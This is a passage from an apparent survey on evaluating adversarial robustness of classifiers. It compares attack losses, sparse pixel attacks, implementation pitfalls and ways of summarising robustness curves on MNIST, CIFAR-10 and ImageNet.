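A temperature that makes two loss curves comparable does not necessarily make the attack reliable. Even a well-calibrated MNIST network is very confident on most images. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that, for a probability-based objective closely related to cross-entropy, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. If an attack balances this objective against the size of the change, no single weighting suits both points.

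The simplest alternative is a margin loss, which is the margin with its sign reversed. Multiplying the logits by 83 multiplies its gradient by 83 but does not alter the signs, so PGD takes the same steps. Croce and Hein point out that extreme scaling could in principle still cause trouble, and they proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which removes the scale altogether:

DLR = −(true class's logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

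For the original 7, whose top three logits are 6, 3 and 2, DLR is −3/4. After the attack lowers the "7" logit to 4 and raises the "9" logit to 5, it is +1/3. Multiplying all logits by the same positive number does not change DLR. Like the margin loss, DLR is positive only when the answer is wrong. It needs at least three classes, so *Busting the Paper Ballot* used a modified version for its two-class ballot reader.

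Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks. The table gives the networks' average accuracy under attack, in per cent, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. APGD is their version of PGD that adjusts the step size automatically.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum | 54.84 | 50.42 | 50.47 |
| APGD | 54.00 | 49.46 | 48.53 |

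Replacing the cross-entropy loss lowered measured accuracy by 4 to 5 points, while improving the step size lowered it by at most 2. On individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. For L2 attacks, the choice of loss made little difference.

A recent defence shows why the check is still necessary. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) describes a masking method that strongly resisted standard gradient attacks but had almost no accuracy left under APGD with the DLR loss. Adding a penalty on the spread of the logits considerably improved accuracy under the DLR attack but reduced it somewhat under the cross-entropy attacks.

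Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, keep the cross-entropy loss but rescale each image's logits so that the gap between the top two always equals a chosen number t. An earlier version set t to 1 by experiment, and the new one calculates the value that minimises rounding error. With two classes, the useful part of the gradient is proportional to t/(1 + eᵗ), which is 0.27 at t = 1, peaks at 0.28 near t = 1.28, and is about 4 × 10⁻⁴² at t = 100. Yu and colleagues report that their method produces stronger attacks than cross-entropy, margin loss and DLR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

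### Maximising loss is not maximising errors

Exact arithmetic would remove the rounding problem, but the change with the highest cross-entropy may still not cause an error, as Robey and colleagues point out. They reason that cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error rate, so a defender who makes it small also keeps errors rare, but an attacker who makes it large may not cause more errors, because the bound can rise without the error rate rising. They conclude that attacker and defender should optimise different objectives.

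Their counterexample compares two altered versions of an image in a 100-class problem. The first version gives the true class a probability of 0.011, one other class 0.009 and the rest 0.010 each. The second gives the true class 0.499 and one wrong class 0.501. The classifier gets only the second version wrong, but the first has the higher loss (4.51, against 0.70), so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first.

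The attacker cannot make this mistake with two classes, because the loss then depends only on the margin. The mistake also depends on the scale of the logits. If the logits for both versions were 100 times larger, the loss would be 0.007 for the first and 0.91 for the second, and the attacker would choose correctly. Large logits make the cross-entropy a better guide to errors in theory, but they make its gradient useless in practice. A margin loss avoids both the wrong choice and the useless gradient.

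On one CIFAR-10 network, ten steps of the margin-based attack by Robey and colleagues lowered accuracy to 43.64%, while 40 steps of ordinary PGD lowered it to 45.91%. The comparison somewhat favours the new attack, which runs its ten steps once for each of the nine wrong classes. Croce and Hein gave each loss the same number of steps, so their experiment is better evidence that the loss itself matters.

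### Overconfidence that imitates robustness

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed that rescaling logits can make a text classifier appear robust, as happened with defensive distillation. They took a language model that labels film reviews as positive or negative and divided its logits by a very small temperature, which raised its average confidence from 97.08% to 99.98%. Accuracy on the original reviews stayed at 88.96%, but accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, rose from 17.82% to 54.35%.

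They then fitted a temperature on held-out reviews, ran the attack on the recalibrated copy, and gave the resulting texts to the unmodified overconfident model, whose accuracy fell back to 17.82%. The overconfident model had seemed robust only because the attack had failed to find adversarial examples, and it was just as easy to fool once the attacker had found them.

Overconfidence can also arise unintentionally. One published method, which rescales gradients during training, scored 56.54% under TextFooler before calibration and 18.36% after. Making the model extremely underconfident also impeded some attacks. The simple fit did not work well in that case, so Raina and colleagues had to search directly for the temperature at which the attack did the most damage. They recommend some form of temperature scaling in every robustness evaluation.

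Training at a high temperature still brought a small improvement after calibration. A temperature of 200 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.79% to 26.83% and lowered accuracy on original reviews by a percentage point. Like the three extra pixels on the distilled MNIST network, this gain is much smaller than an uncalibrated test would suggest.

Some newer defences change the scale deliberately. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies the logits by a new random number for each query. Accuracy does not change, but an attacker who can see only the output probabilities is misled about whether a change to the image helped, so attacks that rely on these probabilities succeed less often.

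An attacker who receives all the probabilities could cancel the random number, at least when there are three or more classes. The difference between two log-probabilities equals the random number times the difference between the two logits, so the ratio of two such differences does not depend on the random number. DLR is such a ratio, so an evaluation of random scaling should include an attack that calculates DLR from the log-probabilities. Rounding could still prevent this, because the attacker cannot recover the difference between two log-probabilities when the model reports the probabilities as exactly 1 and 0.

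## Sparse attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet: a weak attack makes a defence look strong

Defensive distillation made gradient-based attacks fail because its logits were too large. Attacks with a pixel budget can fail even when the computed gradients are exact, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes and turning a black pixel white is a large change. As a result, which defences appear to work depends on which of the best pixel attacks is used. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares these attacks on 12 CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks. One defended network has 75% accuracy under one attack and 35% under another.

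### Why pixel attacks are hard

An attacker with a pixel budget has to choose which pixels to change as well as their new values. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so there are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 of them. PGD changes every pixel at each step, so under this budget it would have to undo the change to all but 20. Zhong and Liu (2024) point out in *Sparse-PGD* that the remaining update often points in a very different direction from the gradient.

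The other difficulty is the size of each change. Suppose that changing one pixel by v gives a margin of 3 − 2v + 4v². Raising the pixel from 0 to 1 then raises the margin from 3 to 5, although the slope at v = 0 is −2, which gives a linear estimate of 1. A change of only 0.1 lowers the margin to 2.84, close to the linear estimate of 2.8.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* proves that the error of such a prediction is at most λC/2, where C is the number of colour channels and λ limits how fast the gradient can change. In the example, λ is 8 and C is 1, so the limit is 4. The error equals this limit, because the predicted change is −2 and the actual change is +2. The paper also reports wrong predictions of this kind in two ImageNet networks. Partway through the attacks, it measured the effect of changing one pixel from the 0.1% of unchanged pixels that the gradient ranked highest.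 The change was predicted to lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but raised it by 0.02 to 0.05.

### Proposing a change and accepting it

Every pixel attack in the comparison repeats two steps. It proposes a change to the current image, then decides whether to keep it.

Sparse-PGD, the attack by Zhong and Liu, gives every pixel a score and changes the k pixels with the highest scores. At each step it uses the gradient to update the scores and the pixel values. If the chosen pixels stay the same for three steps without success, it draws new random scores. One version updates the values of only the k chosen pixels, and the other updates the values of all pixels, including those it might choose later. Both versions keep every change, whether or not it helped.

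Sparse-RS is a random search that uses no gradients. It swaps some of the changed pixels for others picked at random and randomly sets each colour channel of the new pixels to 0 or 1. It keeps the swap only if this brings the image closer to being misclassified. Zhong and Liu combined the two versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS in an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack, which succeeds on an image if any of the three attacks does.

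The 2026 paper introduces gradient-guided random search (GRS), which uses the gradient to propose changes but not to accept them. Each step works as follows:

1. Estimate from the gradient how much each unchanged pixel could lower the margin, and how much each changed pixel is contributing.
2. Draw pixels to add and pixels to drop at random, favouring those with the best estimates.
3. Set each colour channel of the new pixels to 0 or 1, according to the sign of the gradient.
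4. Keep the swap only if the margin falls. Otherwise, avoid the pixels just tried until another swap succeeds.

The second step draws pixels with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is a pixel's estimate in standard deviations above the average. For adding pixels, T is 4, so a pixel two standard deviations above average is 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. For dropping pixels, T is 1 because the estimates are often more reliable for pixels that the attack has already changed, and the ratio rises to 7.4.

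The rule for accepting or rejecting each change matters most. The paper illustrates this with a simple model in which 50 of 1,024 pixels help the attacker, the attack succeeds only if 10 of them are among the 20 pixels it changes, and the gradient contains no information. An attack that keeps every change then succeeds at most once in about 70 million steps, while one that keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps. On real networks, making GRS keep every change raised measured accuracy by 9 to 29 points.

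### The ranking of attacks reverses

The table shows accuracy in per cent after 10,000 steps of each attack. For Sparse-PGD it gives the stronger version on each network.

| Network | Pixel budget | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks | 20 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
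| ImageNet, XCiT | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

The sAT and sTRADES networks were trained on images altered by Sparse-PGD. (TRADES is a training method that balances accuracy on original images against robustness.) Their accuracy is between 75% and 84% under the two versions of Sparse-PGD, but Sparse-RS lowers it to 35% and 61%. On XCiT, a transformer trained to resist L∞ attacks, Sparse-PGD lowers accuracy by almost ten points more than Sparse-RS does.

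Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a defence only with the attack used to train it, because the network may have learned to defeat that attack in particular. Zhong and Liu found an extreme case in which two networks trained against PGD₀, an older pixel version of PGD, scored 56.0% and 61.1% under PGD₀ but only 2.4% and 4.5% under sparse-AutoAttack.

Partway through an attack on sAT and sTRADES, the benefit of changing a pixel that the gradient predicted correlated negatively with the actual benefit (−0.24 and −0.17 respectively), so the pixels that ranked highest tended to be poor choices. On XCiT, the gradient predicted the contribution of already changed pixels well, with a correlation of 0.63, but Sparse-RS does not use this information.

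GRS does well in both situations. In 17 of the 18 main settings, it matches or beats the best single member of the ensemble, and either beats the whole ensemble or comes within one point of it. The exception is the network in the third row.

A sweep over the pixel budget shows how misleading one attack can be. These are accuracies for the sAT network, in per cent:

| Pixel budget | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Gap in points |
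|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.1 | 73.0 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 78.1 | 59.2 | 18.9 |
| 15 | 77.2 | 47.2 | 30.0 |
| 20 | 75.0 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| 30 | 72.0 | 19.5 | 52.5 |

With Sparse-PGD alone, the budget hardly seems to matter. Accuracy falls by 8 points between 5 and 30 pixels, compared with 53.5 points under Sparse-RS. Testing only at 5 pixels would have hidden most of the difference between the two attacks.

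### Every measured accuracy is an upper limit

Another attack might succeed where one has failed, so measured accuracy is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, and measured loss is a lower limit on worst-case loss. At 30 pixels, 72.0% and 19.5% are both valid upper limits for the sAT network, but 72.0% is almost uninformative about its robustness.

Taking the worst result for each image over several attacks, as Athalye and colleagues recommend, tightens the limit. On XCiT at 50 pixels, the three members of sparse-AutoAttack give accuracies of 30.5%, 33.3% and 40.3%:

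| Way of combining the results | Accuracy on XCiT |
|---|---|
| Mean of the three attacks | 34.7% |
| Strongest of the three attacks | 30.5% |
| Worst result for each image, three attacks | 28.4% |
| Worst result for each image, GRS added | 23.4% |

GRS alone gives 26.4%. It is the strongest single attack here, but of the 1,000 images, it failed on 30 that another attack could break.

Combining attacks helps only if they fail on different images. The sAT network's accuracy is 75.4% and 75.0% against the two versions of Sparse-PGD separately, and 73.6% against both together. Adding Sparse-RS lowers it to 35.2%.

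To save time, sparse-AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence and skips any image that an earlier attack has already broken. This doesn't change the accuracy, but it would make a loss curve unreliable, because the curve requires the highest loss that any attack can reach on each image.

### Pixel budget and computing budget

The pixel budget limits how many pixels the attacker may change, and is part of the claim under test. The computing budget limits the steps, restarts and queries (runs of the network) used to search for adversarial examples. Raising the pixel budget makes the defender's task harder, while raising the computing budget only makes the estimate of robustness more accurate. Carlini and colleagues note that few realistic attackers could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000, so a defence should not get credit for withstanding a short attack.

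The amount of computation per step differs between attacks. The GRS paper counts one run of the network as one unit and computing a gradient as two more, so a step of Sparse-PGD or GRS takes three units and a query by Sparse-RS takes one. At 10,000 steps each, sparse-AutoAttack needs up to 70,000 units per image and GRS needs 30,000.

The computing budget can also change which attack looks strongest. Zhong and Liu found that on most networks Sparse-PGD was far ahead of Sparse-RS below about 1,000 steps, but Sparse-RS was still improving at 10,000. GRS had not converged by then either. A simpler version of GRS lowered accuracy on sTRADES to 58.0% in 10,000 steps and to 55.3% in 23,000. Two 10,000-step runs from different random starts together lowered it to 55.8%, with slightly less computation than the long run. But across all 13 CIFAR-10 settings, the two short runs beat the long one nine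 times, so restarts are often a better use of computing time than extra steps.

### σ-zero and pixel budgets on MNIST

MNIST results show the same problem. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) uses a minimum-norm attack of the same name against two MNIST networks trained to resist L2 and L∞ changes, CNN-DDN and CNN-Trades.

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, because a pixel counts fully however little it changes. σ-zero replaces the count with a smooth approximation, where δᵢ is the change to pixel i:

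Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 of a pixel, and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09 of a pixel. After each gradient step, the attack cancels all changes smaller than a threshold. It raises the threshold while the network misclassifies the image, which removes more pixels, and lowers it while the network classifies the image correctly. At the end, it returns the misclassified image with the fewest changed pixels.

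The table shows percentage accuracy on the full test set at a budget of 24 pixels, just below the 25 or so that can be changed to turn one digit into another. Sparse-RS had twice the listed number of steps because it computes no gradients.

| Attack | CNN-DDN, 1,000 steps | CNN-DDN, 5,000 steps | CNN-Trades, 1,000 steps | CNN-Trades, 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-PGD, updating chosen pixels | 34.5 | 18.8 | 32.1 | 16.1 |
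| Sparse-PGD, updating all pixels | 17.2 | 12.7 | 37.8 | 25.6 |
| Sparse-RS | 20.5 | 11.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| σ-zero | 16.3 | 11.4 | 1.9 | 0.3 |

Which network looks more robust depends on the attack. With the stronger version of Sparse-PGD at 1,000 steps, CNN-Trades appears more robust than CNN-DDN, with a robust accuracy of 32.1% compared with 17.2%. With σ-zero it is less robust, at 1.9% compared with 16.3%. VFGA, another attack in the same study, needed a median of 27 pixels on CNN-DDN and 57 on CNN-Trades, while σ-zero needed 16 and 9.

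Training against L2 and L∞ changes seems to have given CNN-DDN and CNN-Trades little protection against pixel changes. At 50 pixels, σ-zero reduces the accuracy of CNN-DDN to 0.02% and that of CNN-Trades to zero. For comparison, the older Carlini-Wagner attack needs about 15 pixels on an undefended MNIST network.

### What a failed check means

Carlini and colleagues list several checks that can reveal a weak attack from its results.

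An accuracy curve that levels off above zero, however large the budget, points to a failure of the attack. FMN, another minimum-norm attack, left CNN-Trades with 85% accuracy at any budget when it ran for 100 steps, but only 0.6% when it ran for 1,000. σ-zero reduced accuracy to zero in 100 steps.

If a one-step attack beats an iterative one, that suggests a bug or bad settings in the iterative attack, which has many chances to improve on a single step. Plotting the loss on one image after every step can help find the cause. If the attack does not make fairly steady progress, its steps may be too large.

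A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a gradient-based attack should do at least as well as random search. If it does worse, gradient masking is the usual suspected cause. Carlini and colleagues advise looking at the individual images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds and working out why the gradient-based attack failed on them.

With pixel budgets, failing this check does not always mean the defence is at fault. Sparse-RS also beats Sparse-PGD on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, lowering accuracy to 6.8% at 5 pixels, compared with 8.7% for Sparse-PGD. On sTRADES, GRS, which uses gradients, beats Sparse-RS. At least part of the problem is therefore how Sparse-PGD uses gradients.

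Carlini and colleagues also recommend trying a few hundred thousand random changes on about a hundred images. If any succeed where the main attack failed, the main attack needs work. Finding none is weak evidence under a pixel budget, because random changes can all fail even when a search that keeps improvements succeeds quickly.

When more steps still lower accuracy, the attack has not converged, and the result depends on when it stopped. On CNN-Trades, increasing the first version of Sparse-PGD from 1,000 to 5,000 steps lowered accuracy from 32.1% to 16.1%. Even an attack that has converged may be weak, because its search can get stuck.

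Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient. The Sparse-PGD curve for the sAT network falls at every tested budget, as it should, but it is still about 40 points too high at 20 pixels.

### Errors in the test software

A strong attack can also give weak results because of its implementation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes three common inconsistencies in robustness tests: different networks and measures of success, unverified implementations of attacks in software libraries, and unequal computing budgets. The paper's benchmark, AttackBench, ran 102 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, with the same limit on computation for each attack. It scores each attack by how close its accuracy curve is to a curve that combines the best results of all the attacks.

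On CIFAR-10, the attack APGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. Gaps like this often come from details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. The combined curve is only an upper limit on the true one, so a high score means only that an attack is close to the best known result.

AttackBench also keeps the best altered image from the whole run, whereas many libraries return the last one. An attack can produce a misclassified image and then end on one that the network classifies correctly, and a program that checks only the last image counts that run as a failure. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) proposed six automatic indicators of problems in an attack run, one of which detects this error.

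A simple control is to run the same attack code on the network without its defence, and on older defences that other attacks have already broken. If the attack fails on these too, its failure against a new defence is not evidence of robustness.

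## Robust MNIST models whose curves cross

Strong attacks make accuracy curves more trustworthy, but the curves still do not always show which of two models is more robust. If they cross, each model is more accurate over part of the budget range, and changing the norm can reverse the order. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) give an early MNIST example in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, where they attacked six models under three norms.

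### Six models under three norms

The leading defence at the time was the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on images perturbed by PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.3. Schott and colleagues compared it with an ordinary convolutional network, a network that first rounds every pixel to black or white, a nearest-neighbour classifier, and two versions of their own model, analysis by synthesis (ABS).

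ABS has ten variational autoencoders, one per digit, each of which generates images of its digit from a short code. To classify an image, the model searches each autoencoder for the code that best reproduces the image, starting from the best of 8,000 random codes and taking 50 gradient steps. It then chooses the digit with the closest match, after penalising unusual codes. Unlike Defense-GAN, it does not pass the generated digit to an ordinary classifier that an attacker could fool. Binary ABS works the same way but rounds the pixels first.

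Comparing distances also guarantees that sufficiently small changes to an image cannot change the model's answer. Suppose the closest generated 7 is at L2 distance a from the image, and the closest generated digit of any other class is at distance b. A change of size ε can move the image at most ε away from the 7 and ε towards the other digit. If we ignore the penalty for unusual codes, the answer stays the same while a + ε < b − ε, or ε < (b − a)/2. With a = 2 and b = 5, no change smaller than 1.5 can alter the answer. The full calculation, which assumes that the search finds the best code, gave a mean guaranteed distance of 0.69 for ABS on MNIST.

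The table shows each model's median distance and its accuracy in per cent at one budget per norm, based on the most damaging attack for each image.

| Model | L∞ median | Accuracy at 0.3 | L2 median | Accuracy at 1.5 | Pixel median | Accuracy at 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.08 | 0 | 1.1 | 8 | 9 | 19 |
| Binary network | 0.34 | 64 | 0.9 | 3 | 11 | 38 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.19 | 22 | 1.5 | 53 | 10 | 34 |
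| Mądry and colleagues | 0.34 | 88 | 1.4 | 35 | 4 | 0 |
| Binary ABS | 0.44 | 77 | 1.3 | 39 | 36 | 82 |
| ABS | 0.23 | 8 | 2.3 | 80 | 22 | 78 |

The network by Mądry and colleagues has the highest accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.3 and the lowest when an attack may change 12 pixels. Changing four pixels per image is enough to make it misclassify half the images, compared with nine for the ordinary network.

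A linear classifier shows how this can happen. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* gives the smallest change that reverses its answer as the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights under L∞, and by the square root of the sum of squared weights under L2. Suppose one classifier has 100 weights of 0.1, another has four weights of 0.5, and both give an image a score of 1. Both need an L2 change of 1. Under L∞, the first needs a change of 0.1 and the second 0.5. But if each pixel can change by 1, an attacker must change ten pixels to fool the first classifier and only two to fool the second. A classifier that relies on a few pixels is therefore harder to fool with small changes across the whole image, but easier to fool with large changes to those pixels.

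Something similar may happen in networks trained against L∞ attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) shows first-layer filters from one such MNIST network, and single large weights stand out in them.

The distances in the table also depend on the attacks. DeepFool, a gradient-based attack, gave a median L2 distance of 9.0 against the network by Mądry and colleagues, while the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label, gave 1.4. Schott and colleagues had only two attacks for pixel budgets, and neither used gradients. One adds random black and white pixels, and the other starts from such noise and restores pixels one at a time for as long as the image stays misclassified. The pixel medians of 36 and 22 for the ABS models could therefore be too high.

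Even under L∞, which model ranks first depends on the budget. At 0.30, the network by Mądry and colleagues leads Binary ABS by 88% to 77%. Its accuracy falls to 50% at 0.34, a level Binary ABS reaches only at 0.44. Straight lines between these points cross at about 0.31, just beyond the budget used in training, so Binary ABS would rank first in a table of accuracy at 0.35.

A loss curve for ABS would need extra care because the model adds a constant to every class's score before turning the scores into probabilities. An image unlike any digit therefore gets a probability close to 1/10 for each class and a loss near 2.303, whereas an ordinary network can be confidently wrong about it and have a much higher loss. Schott and colleagues set the constant so that median confidence on original images was 0.9, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.1 for a correct answer.

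### What later tests found about ABS

If an attacker can choose the most damaging norm for each image, a model's accuracy is at most its lowest single-norm accuracy, which is 39% for Binary ABS and 8% for ABS. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* takes these upper bounds from the original results instead of attacking the ABS models again.

The same paper trained an ordinary convolutional network against L∞, L2 and L1 attacks together (the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes). Each step of the training attack tries a move under every norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The network scored 58.4% when the attacker could choose among the three norms, with budgets of 0.3 for L∞, 2.0 for L2 and 10 for L1. A network trained only against L∞ attacks scored 90.3% under L∞ but 3.7% when the attacker could choose. These results are only roughly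 comparable with those for ABS, which was tested with a smaller L2 budget and a 12-pixel budget instead of an L1 budget.

Part of the robustness of Binary ABS comes from ignoring changes that matter to people. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* reports a measured accuracy of 60% for Binary ABS at an L∞ budget of 0.4. But when changes within that budget made people read an image as a new digit, Binary ABS agreed with them only 8% of the time, compared with 51% for an undefended network. When changes to a few pixels made people read a digit differently, ABS agreed with them 58% of the time and Binary ABS 47%, compared with 80% for the undefended network.

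The approach has not worked as well on photographs. A preliminary version of ABS reached only 54% accuracy on original CIFAR-10 images. Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021), in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, raised this to 95.04% with a much stronger generative model, related to the diffusion purifiers above. But PGD fooled it on all 216 images tested, both at an L∞ budget of 8/255 and at an L2 budget of 0.5. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that MNIST may have been different because Euclidean distance is a reasonable measure of similarity between digits but a poor one between photographs, and because ABS describes an image with a short code, while the newer model's code is as large as the image.

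### Three budgets, three rankings

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* explains crossing curves with two classifiers that both label every original point correctly. The first has a smooth boundary that passes close to half the points and far from the rest. The second has a winding boundary that keeps a moderate distance from all of them. At a budget of ε, the first misclassifies half the points and the second misclassifies none. At 2ε, the first still misclassifies half, but the second misclassifies all of them.

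Adding a few more budgets to a table does not remove the problem. The paper proves that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every budget on the first list and the other is better at every budget on the second. There is therefore no limit to how many times two curves can cross.

Its example with real networks uses CIFAR-10 under L∞. The table converts the published error rates into accuracies, in per cent:

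| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62 | 32 | 8 |
| Robust-loss training | 57 | 43 | 27 |
| Maximum-margin and adversarial training | 58 | 37 | 16 |
| Maximum-margin training for L1 and L∞ | 46 | 26 | 9 |

Adversarial training ranks first at the smallest budget, third at the middle one and last at the largest, where it trails the fourth method by only about one point. Researchers commonly test CIFAR-10 at budgets in this range, so a paper could report any of the three rankings without choosing an unusual budget.

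Training can also shape a curve around the budget researchers plan to report. The paper found a bend in the curves of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks near 0.1, the L∞ budget used to train them. The paper suggests that training may have pushed the decision boundary just past the test budget, which improves the reported score without adding much robustness at larger budgets.

### Thirty defences under four norms

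In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published a much larger comparison of 20 defended CIFAR-10 networks and 10 ImageNet networks under L0, L1, L2 and L∞. They combined several minimum-norm attacks, with up to 12,000 queries per image, and measured complete curves on 1,000 images for each network and norm.

To see how much the budget affects the rankings, they also ranked the networks with AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks shifted by at least five places across the budgets. Under L∞, all ten ImageNet networks shifted by at least two. Some of these shifts may reflect tiny differences in accuracy. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, for example, three CIFAR-10 networks score within one point of each other, so a small change can reorder them.

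Other reversals are large. At an L2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ attacks scores 70.3%, and one trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together scores 58.9%. At larger budgets their curves cross and the second network leads. Under L∞, Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of networks, on ImageNet, whose curves crossed beyond the usual budget.

The choice of norm affects the ranking even more. The CIFAR-10 network that ranks first under L∞ over its whole curve ranks 13th under L0, 14th under L1 and 16th under L2. A network that Zhong and Liu trained against pixel attacks ranks first under L0 and 18th under each of the other norms. The MNIST table shows the same pattern with older defences and weaker pixel attacks.

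### Four ways to summarise a curve

Let ρ(ε) be the accuracy at budget ε, the share of images whose distance exceeds ε. All four summaries below depend on the norm and on the strength of the attacks.

| Summary | Formula | Further choice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at one budget | ρ(ε) | The budget ε |
| Median distance | The ε at which ρ(ε) = 50% | None |
| Normalised area | (1/E) ∫ ρ(ε) dε, from 0 to E | The upper limit E |
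| Defense Optimality Index | Area of the defence / area of the frontier | The pool of defences |

Scionis and colleagues proposed the Defense Optimality Index. Its frontier is an imaginary defence with the largest distance that any defence in the pool achieves for each image. They calculate every area up to the budget where the frontier's accuracy reaches zero, so a defence that matched the frontier on every image would score 100%.

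Three invented defences and three images show how far the summaries can disagree:

| Defence | Distances for the three images | Accuracy at budget 4 | Median distance | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 6, 10 | 67% | 6 | 6.0 |
| B | 5, 5, 5 | 100% | 5 | 5.0 |
| C | 20, 1, 1 | 33% | 1 | 7.3 |

B has the highest accuracy at a budget of 4, A has the largest median, and C has the largest mean. The area under a complete accuracy curve equals the mean distance, because each image counts towards the accuracy until the budget reaches its distance. C therefore also has the largest area, even though it fails on two of the three images at a budget of 1.

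The median distance is easy to interpret and needs no upper limit. Schott and colleagues count failed attacks as infinite distances, which would make a mean infinite but leaves the median finite as long as fewer than half the attacks fail. However, the median describes only one point on the curve. If C's largest distance rose from 20 to 200, its median would still be 1. In Schott and colleagues' table, the binary network and the one by Mądry and colleagues have the same L∞ median of 0.34, but their accuracies at 0.30 are 64% and 88%.

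Hummel and colleagues measured accuracy on MNIST at seven budgets. Joining neighbouring points with straight lines (the trapezoid rule) gives an estimated area of 0.1303 under the PGD accuracy curve up to ε = 0.30. Dividing by 0.30 gives a normalised area of 43.4%, compared with 55.5% for FGSM. These normalised areas are the average accuracies if every budget from 0 to 0.30 is equally likely.

Seven points do not determine the area precisely. If accuracy never rises as the budget increases, the normalised area under the PGD curve could be anywhere from 35% to 52%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the steep part of the curve.

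The upper limit has an even larger effect. Stopping at 0.15 raises the normalised areas to 78% and 86%. If accuracy is essentially zero beyond 0.30, extending the limit to 0.60 lowers them to about 22% and 28%. The network and the attacks are the same in each case, so a normalised area cannot be interpreted without its upper limit.

Changing the limit can also reverse a ranking. In the CIFAR-10 example, with straight lines between the measured points, adversarial training averages 57.0% between 1/255 and 2/255, ahead of robust-loss training at 54.7%. Between 1/255 and 8/255, it averages 31.6%, behind robust-loss training at 41.4%.

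The ordinary area under the accuracy curve weights all attack sizes equally, which also may not suit the application. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023) treat robustness as an expected value, ∫ a(ε) p(ε) dε, where a is accuracy and p is the probability of each attack size. The ordinary area assumes a constant p. They also propose counting only the part of the curve above a minimum useful accuracy. Their example is a mail-sorting system whose mistakes cost more than it saves once its error rate exceeds 5%.

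At that threshold, the MNIST network of Hummel and colleagues is useful under PGD only up to about ε = 0.04. Roughly 70% of the area under its curve lies beyond that point, where accuracy is too low for the mail sorter. On CIFAR-10, McCoppin and colleagues found that, with a threshold of 70%, a network trained at an L2 budget of 0.5 scored higher than networks trained at larger budgets. Training at larger budgets raised accuracy mainly where it was already below the threshold and lowered it where it was above.

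The Defense Optimality Index needs no reference budget, but each defence's score depends on the others in the pool. If the pool contains only A and B from above, the frontier's distances are 5, 6 and 10, with a mean of 7. A then scores 6/7, or 86%, and B scores 5/7, or 71%. Adding C raises the frontier's first distance to 20 and its mean to 12, which lowers A's score to 50% and B's to 42%.

Adding a defence changes the existing defences' scores but not their order. By the budget where the frontier's accuracy reaches zero, every other curve has also reached zero, so each defence's index is its mean distance divided by the same number. The index therefore ranks defences by mean distance and, like the mean, is sensitive to a few very robust images.

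A score can rise when the attack gets stronger. Under L0, one CIFAR-10 network's score rose from 60.8% with 4,000 queries to 64.6% with 12,000. The extra queries could only have shortened the network's distances, so the frontier's area must have shrunk more, by at least 6%. The rankings were steadier than the scores. In six of the eight combinations of dataset and norm, the order was the same with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries.

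Rankings by the index and by accuracy at a single budget can differ sharply. The network trained against three norms together ranks 15th of 20 by accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5 but seventh by the index. The accuracy ranking is more useful to someone who expects only small perturbations, because the network's higher place on the index comes from its robustness at larger budgets.

### When one number is enough

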